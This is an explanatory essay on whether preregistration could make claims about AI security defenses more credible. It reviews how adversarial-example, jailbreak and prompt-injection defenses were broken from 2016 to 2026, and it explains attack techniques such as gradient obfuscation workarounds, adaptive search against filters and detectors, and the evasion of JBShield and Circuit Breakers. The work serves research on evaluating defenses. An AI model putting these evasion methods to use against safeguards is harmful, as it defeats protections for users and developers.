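# Could preregistration make claims about AI safety defenses more credible?

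## What a defense claims and how it is tested

In AI security research, a defense is a method meant to keep an AI system behaving as intended when someone tries to make it misbehave. Some defenses change how developers train a model. Others filter the model's inputs or outputs, or add a few lines of instructions to its prompt. Researchers who propose a defense nearly always publish a number with it, such as the share of attacks that still got through, but these numbers have often been wrong. Other researchers quickly disproved most of the early ones, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses for image classifiers and similar systems.

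Other sciences have also had trouble with published results that did not hold up, and some of them turned to preregistration. Before the results exist, researchers file a time-stamped record of their claim, methods and analysis. The record can be public or under embargo, and no one peer reviews it. Whether preregistration would help with AI defenses depends on what researchers claim about a defense and how they test it.

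### Three attacks

The oldest attack relevant here uses adversarial examples against image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into labeled categories. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, repeated in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a classifier labeled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change too small for a person to see.

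The method behind such images is simple. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would increase the model's error, then moved every pixel by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's internal parameters and J the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The step size, ε, was about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. Such tiny steps have a large effect because they add up across many pixels. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, they shift the output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. The weakness remains after years of work, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks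 Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates for one very common type of image network.

Language models brought two further attacks. One is the jailbreak, an input that a user writes to get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a mild example from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 refused to say which tools someone would need to cut down a stop sign, but answered when the researchers also told it to open its reply with an eager phrase. Their explanation is that training had taught the model both to follow harmless instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and that a refusal was unlikely to follow an eager opening.

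In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. An attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or email, to make the model act against the user's wishes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses a harmless version of this attack in a test taken from earlier work. A user gives the model a task and some text to work on, and the attacker has planted in that text an order to print "HACKED!". The attack succeeds if the model prints the word and drops the task. The same trick is more serious when the model can send email or delete files on the user's behalf. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the guide to terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this form "indirect" prompt injection because it also uses "prompt injection" for prompts that a user injects directly.

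### Who the defense is for

No defense stops an attacker who can do anything. Someone with write access to a model's parameters, for example, can ruin the model. Authors therefore state a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources.

Claims about defenses for image classifiers can be very exact. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) gives a typical claim for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It states that the defense is 95% accurate against an attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A person still sees the same digit after such a change, but Carlini shows a 7, altered within this limit, that a simple classifier labels as a 0.

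The threat model also makes the claim refutable. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, either no experiment could contradict the claim or a trivial one would. Someone who defeats the MNIST defense by changing pixels by 0.4 has learned something useful about its limits but has not broken it, because the claim covers only changes up to 0.3. Language models have no equivalent limit, since almost any text is a legitimate input. A threat model for a jailbreak defense therefore has to specify more about the attacker's access and effort, which leaves more room for vagueness.

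Attackers differ in how much access they have to a system. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's parameters, and can compute exactly how each change to the input affects the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues separate black-box attackers who see the model's probabilities for each possible word from those who see only the finished text, which gives them much less information. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which reports attacks on seven image defenses, a convincing threat model must at least assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the model.

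Limits on an attacker's spending are more contentious. The same paper denies that slowing an attack from one second to ten makes a defense more robust, and Nasr and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an attack that takes a day on a cluster of graphics processors. That is the right standard for deciding whether a defense is secure in the cryptographer's sense. But a company that only wants to make abuse expensive could reasonably claim that its defense holds against attackers with a stated budget.

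### Keeping score

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, on which an attack succeeds under a stated scoring rule. Papers on image classifiers more often report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under attack. The two figures don't always add up to 100%, because papers differ on whether the attack success rate counts images the model mislabels even without an attack. If a classifier labels 98 of 100 images correctly without an attack and 49 correctly under attack, its robust accuracy is 49%. Its attack success rate is 51% if all 100 images count, but 50% if only the 98 it labeled correctly without an attack count. Papers should report the model's ordinary performance alongside either figure, since a chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

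With language models, the result of a test depends a good deal on the scoring rule. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model gave an on-topic response to the forbidden request, whatever its quality or accuracy. They counted a refusal as a failure and anything else, such as a bath bomb recipe in reply to a question about bombs, as unclear. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes filters that the AI company Anthropic built against jailbreaks, uses a stricter rule. A grader compares the response with a list of topics that a full answer would cover, and an attack succeeds only if the response covers a minimum number of them, set by the researchers. A vague paragraph about saws would count against the defense under the first rule but might well not under the second.

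The number of tries matters at least as much. VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for prompt injection against its model Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed on all 200 attempts. When the model was operating a graphical screen interface, with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The success rate of prompt injection against this model could therefore be accurately reported as 0%, 17.8%, 57.1% or 78.6%, depending on the setting and the number of attempts.

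Testers also have to decide how to combine the results of several attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on half the test images, but on opposite halves. Each has a success rate of 50% when reported separately, but an attacker who can use both can fool the classifier on every image. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend scoring image by image and counting the classifier as fooled on an image if any of the attacks succeeds.

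### The enemy knows the system

Security engineers have long refused to rely on keeping a defense's method secret. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system." In the modern version, as given in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), the security of a cipher must rest on the choice of keys alone, and its designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

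Saltzer and Schroeder gave practical reasons for the rule in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial. They thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret, and they valued open designs because many people could review them without making them less secure. The rule still allows small secrets. Carlini and colleagues ask that a secret be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to extract by querying the system. A defense that draws fresh random numbers for every input can meet both conditions. A defense that always adds the same secret numbers to its output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover them by subtracting the expected output from the actual output.

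Results against attackers with full knowledge of a model are stronger evidence than results against black-box attacks, because a model that withstands fully informed attackers will also withstand those who know less, and the reverse does not follow. Black-box tests are still relevant, since most people who attack a commercial chatbot have never seen its parameters, and Vassilev and colleagues describe black-box attacks as the most practical kind.

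### A claim about every attacker, a test of a few

Put together, these pieces give a defense claim its logical form. Let T be the set of all attackers that the threat model allows, and s(a) the success rate of attacker a. The authors claim that

s(a) ≤ τ for every a in T,

where τ is some stated share, often close to zero. The claim is universal: no attacker within the threat model succeeds more often than that. A test tries a handful of attackers from T and reports the best result among them. Since the best of a handful cannot beat the best of the whole set, the measured success rate is, chance variation aside, a minimum for the true one. More attackers, or better ones, can only push it up. A single attacker who exceeds τ refutes the claim, and no number of failed attacks proves it.

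Saltzer and Schroeder called security "a negative kind of requirement," hard to establish because one must show that every possible threat has been anticipated. Cryptographers can sometimes prove mathematically that a system is secure. Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms, so developers adopt most protections because they seem to work.

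Passing many random tests does not show that a defense will withstand an attacker. A system that fails on one input in a billion will pass a million random tests more than 99.9% of the time, but an attacker will search for the input that fails. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, let through no attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers do, attackers' true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Attackers do not choose at random, though, and one who finds a trick that works will use it every time. On a broader prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate against the same model was low but not zero, at 2.0% after 15 attempts.

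The value of a test depends mostly on which attacks it includes. A static attack is a fixed set of inputs made without regard to the defense under test, such as a published list of old jailbreaks. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defense, after considering how it works and where it might fail. General-purpose attack programs run with their default settings fall between the two. Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step method is such a program. When they trained a digit classifier on images it had produced, the classifier's error rate on new images of that kind fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, a real improvement against that one method. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with the attack used in training is likely to overstate robustness, and they consider success against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient."

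A published attack success rate near zero can mislead in two ways. The researchers may have tried several attacks, settings or scoring rules and published only the favorable results, which is selective reporting. Or they may have reported everything they tried, but their attacks were too weak. The second problem is widespread. Nasr and colleagues got past twelve language model defenses with adaptive attacks, though most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

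Preregistration was designed to curb the first problem. Two related arrangements might address more than that. In a registered report, reviewers assess and accept a paper's plan before anyone runs the experiment, so acceptance does not depend on the result. In red-team escrow, which is more a convenient label than an established term, a third party holds the attacks, or a frozen copy of the defense, so that neither side can adjust its work after seeing the other's. The question is how many of the recorded failures an advance commitment could have prevented, and what it would have to include for the attacks to be strong enough to make the test meaningful.

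## Image classifier defenses that were broken, 2016 to 2024

Image classifiers have the longest record of defenses that later failed. It is also unusually clear, because anyone can check a defense's claimed accuracy under a stated limit on pixel changes by running a better attack and counting the mistakes. A fairly small group of researchers did much of this checking, and Nicholas Carlini was on many of the teams. By May 2024 he had broken more than 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones.

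### Distillation and detection

In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues presented defensive distillation, an influential early defense. They trained one network, then trained a second on the first one's output probabilities instead of plain labels. They raised a "temperature" setting during training to soften these probabilities, and returned it to normal afterwards. In one of their tests, the success rate of an existing attack fell from about 95% to below 0.5%.

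Carlini and David Wagner, both then at Berkeley, worked out why. Resetting the temperature left the network with very large raw scores for each label, so its final probabilities were extremely close to 0 or 1. There, a small change to the image makes almost no difference to the probabilities, so attacks that rely on such differences fail. Carlini and Wagner attacked the raw scores instead. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017), they reported a 100% success rate against distilled networks.

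By then several groups had stopped trying to label altered images correctly and were trying to detect and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the ten detectors described in the first seven papers on detection against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Six did much worse than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was present. When the attacker knew everything about the detector, all ten failed. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

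One of the detectors, by Gong and colleagues, was a separate network trained to tell natural images from altered ones. It caught 98% of altered handwritten digits that it had not seen in training. Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and detector into one function with eleven outputs, the ten digits plus "adversarial", where the eleventh score was highest exactly when the detector flagged the image. An ordinary attack that steered this function toward a chosen digit then had to fool both networks at once. It succeeded every time, and the average size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31 on their scale.

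An attacker who merges the two networks still has to choose a quantity to optimize, and Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious choice often made a detector look far more robust than it was. If the quantity varies over several orders of magnitude, for example, the attack can't balance fooling the networks and keeping the change to the image small very well. A team could therefore attack its own detector with full access and honestly report a result that greatly overstates the detector's robustness.

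### Obfuscated gradients

Most strong attacks on image classifiers repeat one small operation many times. In the standard version, projected gradient descent, that operation is Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step method with a smaller step. It follows the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the model's error. After each step the attacker pulls back any pixel that has gone past the allowed limit and starts again from the new image:

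xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the operation that moves pixels back within the limit. If a defense makes the gradient useless, the attack fails and the tester records a high accuracy. The adversarial images still exist, though, and an attacker with a better search method will find them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this problem obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and described three ways a defense can cause it.

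A defense shatters the gradient if it includes an operation with no useful slope. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, and the gradient is therefore zero. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the image through the real defense to get its output, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function stood in for the awkward operation. Many defenses use a filter g that only cleans up the image, so that g(x) ≈ x. In that case the attacker can ignore the filter when computing the gradient:

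∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the filtered image g(x)

Each step is slightly off, but over many steps the attack still reaches its goal.

A randomized defense causes a different problem. If it resizes and pads every image by random amounts, a gradient computed for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. The attacker can average over many draws, because the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

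∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

where t is the random change. Against one defense that randomly switched off parts of the network, averaging ten draws per step was enough.

The third problem arises when a defense puts the image through a long chain of computations before classifying it. The gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow extremely large as the attacker traces it back through the chain. The attacker can get around this by searching only among images that the chain would leave unchanged, or by using BPDA again.

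Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried these methods on the defenses in nine papers from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They chose the papers that argued for robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the threat model each paper had set. For five of the nine defenses, the table compares the accuracy under attack that the original researchers measured with the accuracy under the new attack.

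| Defense | Images and limit on change | Original test | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | CIFAR-10, 0.031 per pixel | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 per pixel | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image (strongest version) | ImageNet, 0.05 root-mean-square | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 per pixel | 32.8% | 0% |
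| PixelDefend, which moves the image toward more typical ones | CIFAR-10, 0.031 per pixel | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 per pixel | 16% | 15% |

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 60,000 small color photographs of ten kinds of object, so random guessing scores 10%. ImageNet is much harder. Among the defenses not in the table, random pruning of the network fell to 0% accuracy and a detector based on distances between neighboring images fell to 5%, although the detector's designers said they had not meant it as a defense. The attack that partly succeeded was against Defense-GAN, which uses a second network to redraw a digit before classifying it and kept 55% accuracy.

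The original tests had been too weak, sometimes by choice. The pruning team had tried only an attack that takes a single step along the gradient. The team behind random resizing had dismissed an attack covering more of the random choices as "computationally impossible", and the PixelDefend team had ruled out attacking the whole system because of the computation required and the vanishing gradients. For thermometer encoding, the published results already showed a sign of weak testing. Adversarial images made on a different model cut its accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack left it at 80%. A white-box attacker can always use a black-box method, so the white-box attack must have been working badly. Little of this looks like selective reporting. These teams mostly published the numbers they got, but their attacks had little chance of succeeding.

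### What held up

The ninth defense, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, survived. They used adversarial training, or training on adversarial images, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done with one-step attacks. Madry's team instead optimized a new attack against the current state of the network throughout training:

minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the worst change δ that projected gradient descent can find within the limit ε, and the outer minimization adjusts the network to withstand it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner measured 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and could not refute the paper's claims. They noted that the paper's evaluation included every check for obfuscated gradients that they recommended. They also could not refute the claims made for cascade adversarial training, a related method, but those claims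 were much weaker.

Adversarial training requires a strong attack in the training loop. The thermometer team had also used adversarial training, but with a weaker attack designed for their encoding, and the combination was less robust than Madry's method without the encoding. Adversarial training against small changes to every pixel also gives a network only limited protection against other kinds of change.

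### Better tests

In their 2019 guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues listed checks for catching weak tests. These include confirming that a many-step attack beats a one-step attack, trying at least one attack that does not use gradients, and removing parts of the defense to see which ones matter. Software can now run some checks of this sort before the attack begins. *Auto-ART* (2026), for example, compares white-box with black-box results.

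By this time many researchers were attacking their own defenses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry, 2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading machine learning conferences. The team circumvented all thirteen, even though nearly all the original researchers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. The defenses were chosen partly as teaching examples, so the result does not give a failure rate for the whole field.

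The original tests were adaptive but incomplete. Some teams reused methods such as BPDA, which had broken earlier defenses, without working out whether they suited the new defense. Others attacked only part of the defense, or gave the attack so many goals at once that it made no progress on any.

One of the thirteen defenses kept only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, which made the error so jagged that the gradient at any single point was misleading. Averaging the gradient over many points near the image gave a usable direction for the attack. Another defense detected altered images by how their scores shifted under random noise. Tramèr and his co-authors evaded this check indirectly, by altering the input until its scores matched those of a genuine image from a different class, which left little for the detector to pick up.

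No single attack worked on all thirteen defenses, and the successful attacks came from studying how each defense worked. Most of the defense teams could have preregistered an adaptive attack, run it exactly as planned and still published the same wrong number.

Also in 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that needs no tuning. Testers do not choose its step size, for example, so they have fewer chances to weaken it by accident or pick settings that make a defense look stronger. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank defended models and has evaluated more than 120. In a large re-test, nearly all defenses were less robust against AutoAttack than their original publications had reported. But because AutoAttack is fixed, researchers could tune a defense to withstand it in particular, so the leaderboard's organizers also invite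 outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

### An impossible accuracy

The guide and the standard attacks did not prevent one of the strangest cases, a defense called Sabre. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a top computer security conference, accepted it for its May 2024 meeting. Sabre, by Alec Diallo and Paul Patras, filters the input to remove adversarial noise and passes the result to an adversarially trained classifier. Diallo and Patras reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%.

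One of Diallo and Patras's graphs showed an accuracy above 60% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5. Carlini explained why no classifier can achieve this. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so every pixel is within 0.5 of middle gray, and the attacker can turn every image into the same gray square. The classifier then has no information about which of the ten digits was there, and it will be right about 10% of the time. Any higher accuracy means that the attack used in the test failed to find changes that exist. Diallo and Patras accepted the theory but replied that it did not guarantee that any particular attack would find those changes.

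In a second odd result, Sabre was 83.57% accurate on a set of spoken commands without an attack and more than 95% accurate under some attacks. Diallo and Patras explained that the filter also removed noise from unaltered recordings. Carlini replied that, if so, leaving the input alone would have been a stronger attack than the ones they used. Neither problem was hard to spot. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the paper, and the model identified both.

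The cause was a bug in the evaluation code. Sabre's filter already had a usable gradient, but the code wrapped it in BPDA, which replaced that gradient with a much worse one. Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line. Sabre's accuracy on MNIST then fell below 5% at a perturbation limit of 0.3, and to 0% when the attack took 100 steps instead of 7. It also fell to 0% on CIFAR-10.

Diallo and Patras then released new code that also rounded pixel values, a step their paper had not mentioned. They told Carlini that rounding had always been part of the defense and that they had left it out of the paper as an unimportant detail. Because of another bug, the rounding function's slope was negative almost everywhere, so the gradient pointed away from the adversarial images. This time Carlini had to add a BPDA wrapper, which again took one line of code. His attack then succeeded on every CIFAR-10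 image, though he tested it on a model he had trained himself with their code. On MNIST it succeeded 21% of the time, compared with the 13% that other researchers had reported in 2017 for a defense that used only rounding.

The authors said that the CIFAR-10 version needed a further adjustment. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks for the details and then asked the conference's program chairs for help, but did not get the details. He published his findings on May 6. Three weeks later the authors released another version, with about 300 lines of changes and a different rounding step that reduced the gradient to zero. Carlini disabled the rounding step while computing the attack, restored it for the final test, and measured 0% accuracy.

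A fourth version of the code, on June 4, removed the rounding. Diallo and Patras said that this code matched their original experiments, although they had earlier called the rounding a necessary part of the defense. When Carlini ran their own test on it, accuracy under attack was 100%, not the 93% reported in the paper. He reasoned that if following the gradient made the model more accurate, going the other way should make it less accurate. He added a minus sign to the step size, and accuracy dropped to 4%.

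Part of the dispute was about what the paper claimed. Diallo and Patras described Sabre as nearly as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones. They used "adaptive" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and they considered attacks designed against Sabre to be outside the paper's scope. Their threat model also excluded attacks that do not use gradients. Carlini objected that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it. Writing down an exact threat model would have exposed this disagreement before the experiments, and freezing the code would have given both sides the same defense to discuss, but neither step would have found the bug.

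This conference had accepted another such paper the year before Sabre. The reported attack success rate was only about 30% when attackers could change each pixel by up to 2.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 1, an attacker can already replace any image with any other.

### Broken papers stay in use

Papers can continue to cite a defense for years after it is broken without mentioning the break. Diallo and Patras compared Sabre with ME-Net, a similar filter that Tramèr and his co-authors had broken in February 2020. Diallo and Patras knew about the break but did not mention it in their paper or try the same kind of attack on Sabre. They replied that they had used ME-Net only as a benchmark and had not presented it as secure.

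Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work had shown to be ineffective. They observed that the field does not usually regard breaking a single defense as a research contribution, so researchers who publish attacks tend to wait until they can break many at once.

Old code makes checking even harder. The same team found 211 sufficiently different defenses with public code and tried to run them all. Most still did not run after a few hours of effort, usually because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions, and the final collection included only 46 papers. The other papers' claims may be correct, but they are hard to check.

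### Image robustness and automated attacks in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training is still the most widely studied defense, and it has improved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed the RobustBench catalog of models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in it is 75.28% accurate under AutoAttack at a limit of 8/255 (about 0.031), the same limit at which Madry's model scored 47%. It is 93.6% accurate on unaltered images, whereas the best undefended models reach 99.5%. The catalog's 98 CIFAR-10 models at this limit, which date from 2018 to 2024, are on average 12 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best undefended model. The average gap is about 7.6 points when Bunzel compares each model with an undefended network of the same or a similar design.

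Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, picked the 1% of training images they expected to be easiest to attack and gave each a wrong label. They trained a network with Madry's method, then tried to push the planted images back to their true labels within the usual perturbation limit. The attack succeeded on 91.10% of the planted images the network had learned to mislabel, compared with 36.82% in the ordinary test. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the planted labels were false and the rest of the training data favored the true ones. But it shows that a network with respectable average robustness can give some inputs almost no protection.

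Defenses that filter images may also still be viable. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defenses that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One seemed robust only because it masked gradients, and it was vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Versions that produced more realistic images lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks. Since the thirteen defenses of 2020 were broken, other teams still need to try to break these versions.

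Some of those attempts could be automated. Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents 51 working implementations of published defenses and asked them to produce adversarial images. They counted a defense as broken if its accuracy fell below half its normal level. In the March 2025 version of the study, the best agent broke 21% of the defenses. It could get gradients from only 22 of the 51, a problem human attackers had also faced in 2018. The attempts cost about 50 cents to four dollars per defense, depending on the model.

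Results improved within months. In the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented in July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses, and several agents together broke 37%. The agents together broke 87% of simplified versions written as homework exercises, so untidy research code was a large part of the difficulty. Such an agent is cheap enough that a conference could run it on every defense it receives. A successful attack would show that a defense is broken, but a failed one would be little evidence that it works, because the agents also failed on defenses that people had already broken.

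Agents have since begun to invent attack methods as well as apply them. In *Claudini* (2026), they started from a library of existing attacks on language models, repeatedly proposed and tested changes without human help, and produced algorithms that outperformed all 30-plus earlier methods in jailbreak and prompt injection tests.

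## Jailbreak and prompt injection defenses that were broken, 2023 to 2026

Many researchers tested their defenses less thoroughly when they moved from image classifiers to language models. By 2025 they mostly ran a fixed list of old attacks, or a general-purpose attack program with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues judged this worse than the practice of a decade earlier. The lessons from image classifiers were well known by then, but they are hard to apply to text.

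### Why text is harder than images

A computer can check whether an attack on an image classifier has worked, but nobody has defined a harmful answer precisely enough to check jailbreaks the same way. Early tests just searched the answer for certain phrases. Most researchers now ask a second language model to judge the answer, but it also makes mistakes. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that judging is hard for people too, since someone without expert knowledge can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

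Text also has no counterpart to the limit on pixel changes in image attacks. Attackers have used role play, very long inputs and strings of gibberish, and some retrain the model. Two teams that claim robustness to jailbreaks may therefore have tested against different kinds of attackers.

Researchers testing a new defense also have no equivalent of AutoAttack to run, because they lack a reliable attack that takes little compute. Pixels can be adjusted slightly, but an attacker can change text only by swapping one token (a word or piece of a word) for another, and the gradient is a poor guide to which swap will help. The best-known program that searches for such swaps, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), looks for a short string that makes the model likely to start its answer by agreeing. In its standard form, it takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string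 of 20 tokens. By comparison, Carlini's attack on the image defense Sabre needed 100 steps. Rando and colleagues describe such text searches as close to random, and people who write jailbreaks by hand often do better.

Developers of commercial models update them without notice and patch them against newly published attacks, so a re-test a few months later may involve a different system.

### Twelve defenses re-tested in 2025

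In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on twelve defenses. The team chose the defenses to cover a range of techniques, so the results do not give a failure rate for all published defenses.

Three of the twelve defenses only change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Robust prompt optimization (RPO) adds a passage that a program has tuned against known jailbreaks. Another three retrain the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, and StruQ and Meta SecAlign against prompt injection. Four are filters that screen text for signs of an attack: Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

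The other two, Data Sentinel and MELON, depend on information the attacker is assumed not to have. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls both times, the instruction to make them probably came from the material it read.

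For each defense the team picked the attacks they thought most likely to work, from four kinds:

- **Gradient search.** They ran GCG, but only against RPO.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model without safety training wrote attacks and saw the defended system's replies and a score. The team then adjusted the model to favor whatever had scored well.
- **Evolutionary search.** One language model rewrote earlier attempts, and another graded the results from 1 to 10. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario.
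- **People.** More than 500 took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

None of these ideas was new. The team argued that existing methods work if the attacker adapts them to the defense and puts enough resources into them.

The team tested eight of the defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model with access to tools does office work while its emails and files contain planted instructions to do something else. The table compares the evolutionary search with a fixed attack supplied with the benchmark. Meta SecAlign is itself a model, and the other rows use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team measured all the fixed-attack figures except the one in brackets. The last column shows how many of the benchmark's ordinary tasks the system completed.

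| Defense | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Meta SecAlign | 5% (its designers reported 2%) | 96% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
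| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

For the other four defenses, the team followed each defense's original test procedure. Against RPO, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time and GCG 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The Data Sentinel paper had reported that the defense missed almost no attacks, including GCG and some adaptive ones. The new attack evaded it every time, and the model then did the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no defense.

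The fixed attack never succeeded against another model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, while the search succeeded 75% of the time. A team could have added a useless defense to that model, run the fixed attack and truthfully published a success rate of zero. A re-test can't show whether the original researchers left out unfavorable results, but weak attacks alone could have produced near-zero success rates like theirs.

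Some defenses did help. Spotlighting cut the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard held it to between 49% and 71% across four models. Nasr and colleagues expected a larger budget to raise the rates for GPT-5 Mini but did not try one. Gemini also completed only about half as many tasks with PIGuard. The prompt-based defenses had almost no effect on task completion, but they barely slowed the attacker. The search typically needed 13 queries to find its first successful attack on undefended Gemini, 14 with Spotlighting or sandwiching, and 46 with PIGuard.

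The search beat MELON more often when the attacker knew how the defense worked. When MELON protected Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defense and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its published method and code.

At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison is uneven, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three contestants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. But anyone who deploys a defense also faces many attackers, so the contestants' combined result is more relevant. It may understate the danger, because the organizers did not tell contestants whether a defense was present.

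### Circuit Breakers and JBShield

Several of the original researchers had tried adaptive attacks, as most image defense teams had by 2020, but like those teams' attacks, theirs were often badly aimed or badly tuned. Circuit Breakers trains a model so that harmful content disrupts its internal processing before it can finish an answer. Its designers had tested it with an attack that changes the numbers representing words inside the model, which requires full access. Derya and Sunar (2026) report in *Revisiting JBShield* that Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to that attack and succeeded 100% of the time against both released models.

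The JBShield defense monitors two signals inside the model, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak attempt, and flags a prompt only if both are high. Its designers tested it against a version of the GCG attack modified to weaken the first signal and strengthen the second, and reported that this version succeeded 0% of the time on Llama 3 8B. Derya and Sunar designed a different modification that reliably kept the first signal low, which is enough to avoid being flagged, and also suppressed the model's tendency to refuse. Their attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five settings, and 53.4% in the best one. Against a version of JBShield that also tries to neutralize jailbreaks, it succeeded 30.7% of the time.

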